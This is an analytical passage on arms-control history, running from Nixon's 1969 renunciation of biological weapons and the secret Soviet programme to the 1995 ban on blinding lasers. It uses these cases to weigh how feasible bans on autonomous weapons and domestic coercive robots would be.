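In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The decision required little sacrifice. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. The United States could already threaten retaliation with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's decision still allowed research on vaccines and other defences. Scientists advising the government also argued that improving these weapons would mainly help poorer countries get a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

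The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections, but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials were suspicious, but the government in Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

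With a delay of 17 years, lasting restraint in the game would require a weight of about 0.96. But American restraint did not depend on Soviet honesty, because the United States saw little value in biological weapons even if its rival had them. In the game's terms, holding back alone scored not much worse than joining in. Military robots are different, because drones already cause most of the casualties in Ukraine and nuclear weapons cannot replace them.

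Blinding lasers are a closer comparison, because states banned them through the CCW itself. The protocol they adopted in October 1995 forbids states to fight with lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or to transfer such lasers to anyone. That month, the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been developing. China, which had been advertising a blinding laser for export that year, later joined the protocol too.

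The ban on blinding lasers took away little that armies needed. They could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident, and they already had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The idea of soldiers coming home blind also horrified troops and voters on every side.

The wording of the ban on blinding lasers required countries to give up little, but it also makes the ban easy to evade. Whether a laser is banned depends on what its designers intended, and there are no inspections. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and some of these can cause permanent eye damage at close range. A country could build a laser much more powerful than dazzling requires and claim it was meant only to dazzle.

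A ban on autonomous weapons in general would require armies to give up far more than the laser protocol did. A ban on using autonomous coercive systems at home would be closer to the protocol in this respect, because armies could keep the machines they wanted for war. But it would have a weakness similar to the protocol's if it depended on what a robot was designed to do, because a government could say that the machines outside parliament were there to detect bombs.
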